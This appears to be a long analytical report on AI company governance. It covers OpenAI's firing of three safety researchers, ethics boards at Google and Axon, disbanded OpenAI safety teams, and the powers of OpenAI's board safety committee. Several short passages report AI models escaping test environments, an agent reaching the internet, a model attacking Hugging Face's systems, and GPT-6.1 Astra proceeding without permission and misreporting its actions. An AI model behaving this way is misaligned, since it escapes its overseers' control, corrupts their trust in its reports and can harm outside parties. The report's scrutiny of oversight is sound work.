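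A minority party can ask such questions but usually cannot compel an answer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November's elections. Their committee chairs will have subpoena power from January 2027, and several have promised to use it on technology companies.

### Which facts are settled

Nobody seems to dispute that OpenAI dismissed all three after an internal investigation, that Korbak and Balesni communicated with Greenblatt, or that some of the Signal chats used disappearing messages. Wang acknowledges that she opened a sensitive email meant for an executive. OpenAI acknowledges that the researchers had criticised it and says it valued the criticism.

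The two sides disagree about whether the researchers mishandled information, whether the rules were clear, and whether the reasons given to the researchers were the real ones. Much of this disagreement is less direct than it looks. The letter says that Korbak "made every effort" to follow the policies as they then stood, which does not rule out a violation. OpenAI says that its policies were clear but does not specify which ones.

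Several important facts remain undisclosed:

- the information that OpenAI believes each researcher mishandled, and the rule each one broke
- the further breach of trust that OpenAI says the letter left out
- whether OpenAI ever traced the leak to The Information
- what happened to the other people its security team questioned
- who made the final decision

In their letter, the researchers mention a rumour that they shared a board-level memo. They say nobody at OpenAI raised this with them before they left, and they believe the rumour stems from a mistake. Outsiders should probably not count it for or against anyone until somebody makes the claim under their own name.

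### Why enforcement and retaliation look alike

When a company says little about dismissing someone for a leak, outsiders learn almost nothing about whether the leak was genuine. If it was, the company has good reasons to say little, such as protecting the employee's privacy, avoiding a defamation suit and keeping the secret from spreading further. A company that invented the leak as a pretext also says little, because details would expose it.

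The timing of a dismissal is weak evidence of retaliation, because raising concerns is part of a safety researcher's job. If a researcher raises one every few weeks, a dismissal for any reason will come within a few weeks of a concern. Safety staff also handle sensitive information and talk to outsiders, which makes them unusually likely to be investigated in a good-faith leak inquiry and also exposes them to retaliation.

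Proof that a researcher broke a rule might not show that the company dismissed him for breaking it. If half the company breaks the rules by using Signal for work, and managers ignore this until a critic does it, the company may have dismissed the critic for his criticism. Motives can also be mixed. An executive might sincerely believe that a breach was serious even though he would have forgiven it in someone less troublesome.

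SB 53 gives the courts a way to handle mixed motives, but it would only partly help these three. Korbak raised worries about METR's access, and Balesni about opaque designs, with people inside OpenAI, who are among the recipients the law covers. A court would still have to decide whether those worries described a specific and substantial danger, and OpenAI would no doubt argue that they were ordinary research disagreements. The law does not cover messages to Greenblatt, who is not on its list of recipients, and the federal bill would probably leave the same gap. An employer can therefore say that it punished the unprotected conversation, not the protected one, and the employee must show that this is untrue.

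There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's strictness. Details of a model's architecture are very valuable to competitors, and Pachocki worried that publicity about Astra could start a race towards models nobody can monitor. The researchers themselves say that The Information's article damaged their efforts to prevent such a race. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* adds that police had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging a sensitive meeting at the company. A security team in that position would naturally be interested in deleted messages to a suspected leaker.

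But deleted messages are weak evidence of wrongdoing. Korbak calls the setting that deletes them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and people who handle secrets have reason not to leave them on a phone. The setting also deletes any messages that might have cleared the researchers. They can also point out that OpenAI gave no written reasons and removed three prominent advocates of outside scrutiny at the same hour.

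Balesni wrote that part of him hoped the explanation was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. A sincere investigation can still reach the wrong answer, particularly if the investigators don't understand what a safety researcher's job involves.

In any of these cases, the dismissals may discourage other staff from speaking up. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns, and Wang worries that they will not tell outside assessors what is going on. Both have an interest in saying so, but their worry is plausible because an employee who doesn't know which conversation got a colleague fired will tend to avoid all such conversations. Zvi noticed that current OpenAI staff had said nothing in public about the dismissals. They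 may be frightened, or they may know facts that make them less sympathetic to the dismissed employees.

### What an independent reviewer could find out

A reviewer with access to OpenAI's records could not read anyone's mind, but could test the two accounts in several ways.

The reviewer would do best to start with the other employees whom the security team questioned. If some of them had used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain the difference. The reviewer could then look at how the company had treated similar breaches by people who had never criticised it. The charge of retaliation would be much weaker if the company had dismissed them too, and considerably stronger if it had only warned them.

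Earlier disputes are less useful for comparison, but they help explain why many outsiders distrust OpenAI's account. In April 2024 the company dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that he had earlier taken security concerns to the board. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, the disputed material apparently included a planning timeline, which he says OpenAI had already published. He also said a lawyer had asked him before his dismissal whether he was loyal to the company.

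In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. It said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Google also cited violations of its rules when it dismissed the ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell in 2021.

These cases are similar, but critics remember the dismissals that look suspicious and never hear about the ordinary ones. A reviewer would need a full list of dismissals to tell whether there is a pattern. Zvi points out that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong, and that this made the company look worse. His case suggests one reason OpenAI was vague in 2026.

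It should be fairly easy to establish from documents how clear the rule was. The reviewer could read the policies in force in July and August, the agreement with METR, and the authorisation to speak to Greenblatt that Balesni says he had. The reviewer could also ask whether anyone told Korbak not to use Signal and whether his managers used it for work. A rule that OpenAI wrote down after the event, or that nobody mentioned to the person running an unprecedented investigation, would be a poor basis for dismissal. Anthropic's October agreement with METR names model architectures among the subjects that staff should not share, which shows that a company can write such a rule in advance.

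The public timeline is consistent with either a genuine leak inquiry or retaliation. The Information's article came out on 1 September, the leak inquiry began within weeks, and the dismissals followed the phone checks by about a week, as one would expect if the inquiry was genuine. But the dismissals also came about five weeks after METR's embarrassing report and less than three weeks after Altman promised outside assessors more access. Internal records could help show which explanation is right. An email from August about how to get rid of Korbak would strongly suggest retaliation. A dated security finding that first drew attention to him, written by someone who knew nothing of his views, would support the company's account.

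Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, but the person who delivers such news often didn't make the decision. A reviewer should find out who chose the names, who recommended dismissal, who approved it, and whether any of them had opposed the researchers over METR's access or the new architectures. Retaliation would be harder to believe if the decision-makers had no stake in those arguments, but the reviewer would still have to check what they had heard from colleagues who did.

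Some facts would probably stay unknown. The deleted messages may be unrecoverable, and a reviewer hired by OpenAI could not compel Greenblatt to talk. Greenblatt would also have his own reputation to protect.

The Safety and Security Committee could commission such a review, since the researchers wrote to it and the dispute concerns safety oversight. Balesni says that he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, so both are potential witnesses and should have no say in choosing the reviewer or setting the mandate. In a short report, the reviewer could state whether a clear rule existed, whether OpenAI applied it evenly and whether the people who decided were independent of the dispute, without describing a model's architecture or repeating a private message.

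Even without a reviewer, OpenAI could usefully share its case against the three with them. Its preference for privacy is only a reason not to publish that case. Balesni has publicly invited the company to put its concerns to them in writing.

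## Ethics boards and internal ethics teams

Korbak, Balesni and Wang argued for caution as individual employees. Some companies give the job of objecting to a group instead. An ethics board is a panel of outsiders who advise a company on its plans, and an internal ethics team is a group of employees who study the harm the company's products might do. Neither can normally stop anything, unlike a committee of directors, which acts with the authority of the company's board.

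The table compares two groups at Google with one at Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras.

| | What it could see | Whom it could bind | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external council (2019) | Whatever Google chose to bring to it | Nobody | Google closed it after nine days |
| Axon's ethics board (to 2022) | Products Axon was still only considering | Nobody, though Axon had promised to consult it | Nine members resigned |
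| Google's Ethical AI team (2020–21) | Google's research, from the inside | Nobody | Both its leaders left within three months, and Google put a new executive in charge |

### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Google had published its AI Principles the year before, after a backlash over Project Maven, its AI work for the Pentagon. According to 9to5Google (2019), an internal "responsible innovation team" already made initial assessments, and groups of senior experts and executives handled the hardest cases. The council would add outside opinions on subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning.

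Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) named eight members. Five were academics, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the AI ethics specialist Joanna Bryson. The others were William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state; Dyan Gibbens, who ran an automation company working in energy and defence; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions. In the announcement, Google did not promise members access to internal documents or a reply to their advice. On those terms, the council could have commented on general policy but could hardly have reviewed products.

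By 1 April almost a thousand Google staff, academics and other people in the technology industry had signed a letter protesting against the council's membership, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). They objected mainly to James. Google had said it wanted "diverse perspectives", and a council that pleased all its staff might have had little credibility with conservatives. But anyone who advises on fairness should expect questions about their own views on it.

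On 4 April, Google added a note to its announcement saying that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that the company was "going back to the drawing board", rather than replacing a member or explaining how it had chosen them. The decision shows that a company can abolish an advisory body as easily as it can create one. But because the council had apparently not yet met, its failure provides little evidence about whether outside advice can improve a company's decisions.

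### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon's board lasted several years, so there is more to judge it by. Its members saw products the company was considering as well as those it sold. In the spring of 2022 they considered a small pilot study in which police would use a Taser-equipped drone only where it might save an officer from firing a gun.

The board voted 8–4 against the pilot. It knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so it also set out the controls a responsible trial would need, and it had begun work on a public report. According to Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), Axon then announced a much larger plan on 2 June, shortly after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. The company would station Taser drones in schools and other public places and surround them with cameras streaming live video. The board had for years warned Axon against real-time,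 persistent surveillance.

Barry Friedman, the chair of Axon's ethics board, told The Markup (2023) that he had "begged" Rick Smith, the company's chief executive, not to announce its Taser drone plan without consulting the board, "as our operating principles required". MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported that Smith told the Associated Press the drone could save lives and the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety. Smith could have consulted the board first and still raised the idea publicly.

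Nine members resigned on 6 June. Most accounts put the board's size at 12, which matches the number of votes cast, though Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) gives 13. If 12 is right, at least one of the nine had voted for the pilot. That person had accepted a limited trial, so must have objected to the bigger plan, the broken promise or both. The joint statement criticizes both, and its signatories had put up with Axon rejecting their advice before.

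Axon paused the project within days of announcing it. The resignations probably helped, but so did a public outcry. The digital rights group EFF (2022) thanked both the board members and the people who had complained on social media. It disclosed that one of its own lawyers was among the nine members who resigned.

The following year Axon bought a company that makes military drones, according to The Markup. The purchase does not show that Axon still planned to put Tasers on drones in schools, but the nine board members best placed to ask had already resigned, which was their strongest form of protest. Any successor board would have the same weakness unless Axon committed to hearing its advice before announcing a product.

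### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Google's Ethical AI team could examine the company's work much more closely than an outside panel could. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, both well-known researchers on bias in AI, led the team in 2020. They could publish their findings only if the papers passed an internal review.

Gebru had worked on a paper on whether language models could become too big and whether they increased prejudice and inequality. Google told her not to publish it. Jeff Dean, who ran the company's AI research, wrote to staff that Google's reviewers needed two weeks and had received the paper a day before its deadline, according to AI News (2021). He added that someone had approved it for submission without waiting for their comments.

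A missed deadline is an ordinary reason to hold up a paper, unless Google let other papers through in less than two weeks.

In a December 2020 message to an internal mailing list, Gebru accused Google of paying lip service to diversity. She says that her managers called the message inconsistent with a manager's duties and fired her at once. Dean told staff that she had offered to resign and the company had accepted. Fortune (2020) reported both versions. Either way, a leader of the ethics team had left after a dispute over whether she could publish criticism of a technology Google was developing.

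Thousands of employees signed a petition demanding transparency about Gebru's departure, and Google began an internal review that took more than two months. Mitchell emailed Google, calling its treatment of Gebru a "terrible decision". Shortly afterwards, the company put Mitchell under a separate investigation, reportedly over the copying of company files.

The two inquiries ended on the same day, 19 February 2021. Google told staff about new policies that followed from the Gebru review. Hours later it dismissed Mitchell after a five-week investigation, saying it had confirmed "multiple violations of our code of conduct", according to VentureBeat.

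Outsiders had no good way to tell whether Mitchell's dismissal was fair, but they could see that Google announced the finding against her and not what the other review had found about the managers who handled Gebru's exit. The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher* (2021) notes that the email to staff listed changes without acknowledging any findings. Even the changes became public only because reporters obtained internal messages. OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review disclosed more than Google did.

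Dean apologised, writing that Google "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity", as quoted in Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). The apology covers how Google treated Gebru as she left, but leaves open whether it should have blocked the paper or parted with her.

### What Google changed

Google's changes covered four areas:

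- **Leadership.** On 18 February Google brought its responsible AI teams together under Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering. She reported to Dean, according to Grant and Bass (2021).
- **Research review.** Google said it would streamline its process for publishing papers. Executives told a staff meeting that they would change the review procedures before July, according to a recording described in Reuters' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (2021).
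- **Exits.** Human resources staff would review "sensitive" departures, according to KTVZ's *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits*.
- **Diversity.** Google would more than double the staff who work on retaining employees, and would grade executives partly on diversity goals, as NDTV reported.

Croak's appointment gave the ethics researchers a more senior advocate but did not make them more independent, because Dean, the executive at the centre of the dispute over Gebru, remained above them. If he and Croak disagreed about a paper, his decision would presumably stand.

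The exit procedure could have done more, since it involved someone from outside the manager's team. But Google dismissed Mitchell on the day it announced the procedure, and did not say whether human resources had reviewed and approved her dismissal or the procedure did not yet apply to her.

The promise on research review mattered most to the team's work. A faster process would help researchers whose papers are delayed, but Gebru's complaint was that managers could suppress an unwelcome result. Addressing that would have required written reasons for a refusal and an appeal to someone outside the management chain. Gebru wrote on Twitter that Google had adopted some of what she had asked for "without holding anyone accountable".

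Google does not appear to have published the review or any later account of how the new procedures worked. In October 2026, Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns* relayed a BBC report on two researchers who had left the company's main AI laboratory. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, doubted that Google could monitor how the US military uses its technology. Google replied that staff have dedicated channels for raising concerns and that it forbids retaliation. But some current and former employees told the BBC they feared for their careers if they spoke publicly about the military work.

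This is weak evidence about the 2021 changes, because the dispute concerned military contracts and arose more than five years later. It suggests only that some Google staff still do not trust the company's assurances.

### How OpenAI's safety teams disappeared

OpenAI is a good test of how secure an internal unit is because it has reorganised its safety staff so often. In 2023 it created a superalignment team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. It publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to the work, according to Lawfare.

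Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The company said it had begun weeks earlier to integrate the team's work more deeply into its research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

Five unnamed people familiar with the team spoke to Fortune (2024) and supported the complaint Leike had made under his own name. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never fulfilled the pledge. The five said the shortage got worse after the board's confrontation with Altman in November 2023, perhaps because Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman had cost the team influence.

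The dissolution does not by itself show that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously, as Lawfare's article infers. A company might sensibly reorganise a team that had just lost both its leaders, and safety researchers who work alongside the people building a model may influence it more than a separate group would. The team's shortage of computing power is stronger evidence against OpenAI, because it began while the team still had its leaders and could prevent the team's most ambitious work even if the team stayed open.

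The claim about integration also depends on people staying. That August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about 16 were left of some 30 staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks). This was a rough estimate by a critic of the company, but if it was roughly right, much of the expertise had left the company rather than moved to other teams.

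More changes followed:

- **October 2024.** OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team and absorbed the work into other groups. Miles Brundage, who had advised the company on the subject, announced this as he left. He was also one of the nine who had resigned from Axon's board.
- **Early 2026.** OpenAI disbanded its seven-person mission alignment team and moved the staff elsewhere, as reported in Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left the company by August.
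- **July 2026.** OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under Mia Glaese, with the new title of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second such merger in less than two years.

The loss of the mission alignment team mattered less for safety than its name suggests. OpenAI set it up in 2024 to promote the company's mission to the public and its own employees, not to do safety research. Including it in a list of abolished safety teams weakens the argument the list is meant to support.

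In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. The newspaper said this happened at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that the newspaper and OpenAI largely agree on how the work is organized, with different senior staff leading the work on biological and cyber risks. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

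Specialists may do better work among colleagues in their own field, and Jain can still bring their assessments together. The risk is that nobody below her is responsible for dangers that span several fields, such as a model that is skilled at both hacking and deceiving its monitors. The July merger is another concern because Glaese now answers for both research deadlines and safety objections. If the two conflict, a separate head of safety would at least have made the conflict visible to someone above her.

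As far as the public record shows, OpenAI made these changes without needing the consent of anyone outside management. Outsiders learned of most of them from journalists or departing staff. The company's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, also left in August after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Even a well-informed internal unit with able staff can therefore last only as long as executives want it to.

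### Whether advice is worth having

Critics of ethics boards usually complain that a company gets credit for having one but can ignore its advice. The company picks the members, decides what to show them and may cite them whenever someone questions its ethics. At worst, the board is a symbolic reform that signals change without altering decisions. It may also do harm if legislators conclude that the company is already adequately supervised.

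Axon's board is the best counterexample. Its former members say it influenced the company's decisions to keep facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool for collecting social media data. They also say it led Axon to set up a coalition of community leaders to comment on its products. They wrote this while resigning in anger, so they had little reason to flatter Axon. However, they had some reason to want to believe that their years of work had mattered, and Axon might have made some of these choices anyway for fear of bad publicity. Still, the examples are specific, and an advisory board that prevents even one bad product has probably justified its modest cost.

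Advisers can also warn people outside the company. Legislators usually learn about a police technology once departments are buying it. Axon's board saw ideas years earlier and could discuss them publicly, whereas Google's Ethical AI researchers needed their employer's permission to do so with their own work. However, an internal team sees more and can run its own experiments, so a company that wants good advice has reason to keep both.

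Giving an ethics board a veto would answer the complaint that companies ignore it, but it would also give power to outside advisers whom nobody elected and who normally owe the company none of the legal duties that directors do. Axon's panel split 8–4 over the pilot, and a reasonable person could ask why eight outsiders should have the final say on a small trial of something that might replace a police officer's gun.

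This argument works against giving the board a veto but not against a duty to consult it, which Axon had already accepted. Waiting for the board's opinion would have delayed the company by a few weeks at most. But the board's members had no way to enforce Axon's promise to consult them, so once Smith had decided, they could only plead with him or leave. A written right to publish their advice before any announcement would have given them another option.

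## Board safety committees and the conditions set by state attorneys general

A committee of directors can do more than Axon's ethics board could, because the full board can delegate some of its authority over the company to the committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a model's release. Since October 2025, agreements with two state attorneys general have also prevented OpenAI from abolishing the committee at will, the way Google abolished its council.

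### What a director has that an adviser lacks

A director owes duties of loyalty and care and can be taken to court for breaching them, whereas an adviser who gives careless advice risks little more than embarrassment. At an ordinary company such as eXp, a shareholder usually brings the case. OpenAI's safety committee belongs to a nonprofit, which has no shareholders, so that role falls to the attorney general. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits under state law. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

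Directors can also demand company records and call in executives to answer questions. If a board has put a committee in charge of releases, executives who release a model without the committee's approval are defying the board, which can dismiss them.

Directors might not use these powers. Most of them work part-time, and they get much of their information from the executives they oversee.

### From Altman's committee to Kolter's

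OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the same month the company dissolved its superalignment team. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safety processes and recommend changes. Its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, who was therefore helping to judge safeguards for which he was responsible. The review needed information from him, but he could have provided it as a witness rather than as a member.

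In September 2024, after the review, OpenAI turned the committee into an independent oversight body without Altman. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The Decoder lists the other members as D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that the committee could delay a launch over safety concerns.

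The members were "independent" in that they did not work for OpenAI. They still served with Altman on the board, and D'Angelo had joined the unanimous vote of confidence in him six months earlier. Even so, removing the chief executive from the body that reviews his products was an obvious structural remedy.

The board recorded the committee's powers in a written consent dated 15 September 2024. OpenAI had still not published it two years later.

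### Why two attorneys general had a say

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later added a business that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed to let a new company run everything and leave the nonprofit to do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI had to satisfy Kathy Jennings in Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta in California, where it is headquartered. Jennings had opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser.

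OpenAI changed the plan under pressure from both attorneys general. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new company, OpenAI Group, and received a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a business that must consider society's interests as well as its shareholders'. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* explains that the company's directors decide how to weigh those interests. Under that rule alone, they could legally have balanced a safety risk against a quarter's revenue, so the attorneys general asked for stricter terms on safety.

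### The California memorandum

Bonta's office and OpenAI set out their agreement in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. These are the clauses that matter most for safety oversight:

| Clause | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| 2 | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. |
| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests. |
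| 9 | The safety committee stays with the Foundation. A contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. |
| 10 | The committee's chair may not be a company director. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they get on AI safety and security. |
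| 11 | The committee can require mitigation measures, up to halting a release, even if a model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds. The attorney general gets advance notice of material changes to this authority. |
| 13 | The company gives the Foundation the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides. |
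| 14 | Within a year, at least one director besides the chair serves only the Foundation. |
| 17 | The company publishes a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. |
| 18 | Members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee are available to meet the attorney general's staff twice a year, and senior people from the company are available every quarter. |
| 19–20 | The attorney general gets 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of the Foundation's special shares or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review such a step. |
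| 21 | Directors who sit on both boards take annual training in the duties they owe to each. |

Clause 11 is the strongest condition. AI developers usually write their own release tests and can release a model that passes them, but this clause lets the committee block the release of a model even if it has passed. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told CalMatters that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee.

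However, the clause expressly lets the committee halt only a release, and the Hugging Face attack came mostly from a research model that OpenAI had not released. The committee also oversees the development of models, and a "mitigation measure" could presumably include stopping a test. But the wording is unclear enough that a company in a hurry might argue that the committee can't stop one.

Clause 9 is hard for outsiders to assess. The approval right must be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring, but the public does not know what that practice was. The contract that defines the right goes to the attorney general, not the public. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, pointed out in its September 2026 review that OpenAI has never publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. The coalition asked, for example,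 whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

Clause 10 lets Kolter sit in on the company's board meetings, but what he hears there depends on what management tells the directors. OpenAI's incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the June 2026 security alert that preceded the Hugging Face attack, so it probably never reached the directors' papers. Clause 13 lets the Foundation bypass management by asking for access to employees, but someone has to know what to ask them. Requiring the security team to report such alerts directly to the committee would have been more useful.

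The notice provisions mostly concern corporate control. OpenAI must give Bonta three weeks' notice before moving its headquarters, but no clause requires it to tell him promptly if one of its models breaks into another company's systems. The regular meetings might cover such a breach, although the Foundation directors who must be available for them come from the mission and strategy committee, not the safety committee.

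Under clause 21, the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers train directors that they owe their loyalty to the mission. Directors might take this training more seriously if the Foundation had chosen who gives it.

Despite these gaps, an outsider can enforce the agreement, which was not true of Axon's promise to its ethics board. The San Francisco Superior Court hears any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

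### Delaware's conditions

Jennings announced her own conditions on 28 October 2025, and they largely match California's. Under both, the company's directors must consider only the mission on safety issues, the committee stays with the Foundation and can halt a release, and the committee's chair does not sit on the company's board. According to her office's summary, Jennings will also receive advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which sounds broader than California's list of four events.

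Attorneys general can also use their general powers over charities. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that either office could, in principle, intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The office would need evidence of why the directors approved the release, and minutes seldom record a bad motive. Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the testing that led to the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

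### What the committee has done with its powers

The best evidence that the committee uses its authority is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*. He said that, besides making two formal requests for a delay, the committee had held up models "many other times" by asking for more information before its final review. He said there had been no pushback. Lopatto and Field's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* also reports his remark about the two formal requests.

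Kolter was under oath, and his testimony could easily have been checked against OpenAI's records, so the delays very likely happened. But the public does not know which models they affected, how long they lasted or what worried the committee. Delaying a release for a week so that a test can finish is much easier than refusing to release a model that customers are expecting. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything expensive.

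OpenAI slowed down several times in the following months:

- On 7 August it said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities.
- On 18 August it announced the two-week pause in some of its training. Pachocki, the chief scientist, said that OpenAI wanted to be "extremely confident" that it understood its models' capabilities, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).
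- In late September it paused work on its most capable models after an agent in training got onto the internet.
- By 28 September it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

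It is unclear whether the committee demanded these steps, approved them or heard about them afterwards. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes the last step as OpenAI's own choice. Pachocki and Jain both work for the company, but this is weak evidence either way because board committees often leave announcements to management. If executives shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because they expected the committee to refuse it, that would be a good sign, but outsiders cannot distinguish this from a decision in which the committee had no part.

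The September pause also shows that a committee of part-time directors cannot make decisions as quickly as an incident requires. According to Mint, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the agent after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, although the August plan had allowed them 30 minutes. The committee can, however, require a time limit in advance and ask afterwards why staff missed it.

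The committee's role in the Hugging Face incident is just as unclear. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes from test environments. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident, which is normal for a board committee but awkward here. If the members knew about the earlier escapes, they are supervising an inquiry into warnings they received themselves. If they did not know, investigators need to find out why, and the answer may embarrass the executives on whom the committee relies. Someone who had no part in the events should handle the part of the investigation that concerns what the committee was told.

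### Staff and standards

Kolter told the court that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. They work for the company, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone whose job was to help the committee oversee the company, although it had hired people to run its grants. As of September, the Foundation also had no chief executive.

Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so this may not be a full account of his views, but it fits what outsiders can see. METR's team needed six days on site and extensive AI assistance to understand one incident. A handful of directors with other jobs could not do this for each new model, and without their own staff they must rely on the company's summaries.

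The committee also needs an up-to-date standard to hold the company to. OpenAI last updated the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, although it had promised to review it at least once a year. The framework therefore does not mention the committee's power to stop a model that meets the thresholds. It also does not specify safeguards for models at the critical level. OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it in cybersecurity before OpenAI had done so. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI still had not revised the framework in September, after it had restarted its largest training run.

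In its August post on the training pause, OpenAI accepted that it needed an approach beyond the current framework. Writing the standard before the model arrives is one of the few jobs well suited to a slow, part-time committee. The public record does not show whether this committee pressed for such a standard to be written in advance.

### Paul Christiano and the report card

On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who had advised the US government, to its board. His appointment brought the number of directors who sit only on the Foundation's board to two, meeting the one-year deadline about six weeks early.

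He clearly satisfies Delaware's condition, which calls for at least two directors who are not on the company's board. California's wording is a little awkward because it refers to "at least one current" director of the nonprofit. This could mean that somebody already on the board in October 2025 had to give up a seat at the company, which would have reduced the number of people on both boards rather than only their proportion. But even OpenAI's critics have not insisted on that reading, and the attorney general's office may never have intended it.

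The *OpenAI Report Card*, published around the first anniversary of the agreement, credits OpenAI for the appointment but little else. It comes from campaigners who had complained to Bonta in May 2026 that the boards lacked "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". By their count, two of the Foundation's eleven directors do not sit on the company's board. On governance, they conclude that OpenAI "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent".

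The share of directors who serve only the Foundation appears to have risen from one in eight (about 13%) at the restructuring to two in eleven (about 18%). At the restructuring, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also serve on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026, and Christiano became the eleventh Foundation director and the second to serve only the Foundation.

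The campaigners also suggest that the appointment was a public relations move, since it came soon after the Hugging Face attack. They may be right, but the new director has the same vote as any other director, whatever the reason for the appointment.

Other parts of the card are less reliable. It says that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team right before the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI denies dissolving the team, and the *Financial Times* reported that the change came after the attack. The card also says that OpenAI removed safety from its mission during the restructuring, but Not For Private Gain, a critic of OpenAI, rates the company as compliant with the clause that protects the mission.

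### Should the same people sit on both boards?

OpenAI does not seem to have published a detailed defence of the overlap. OpenAI's *Our structure* emphasises the Foundation's control, since the Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

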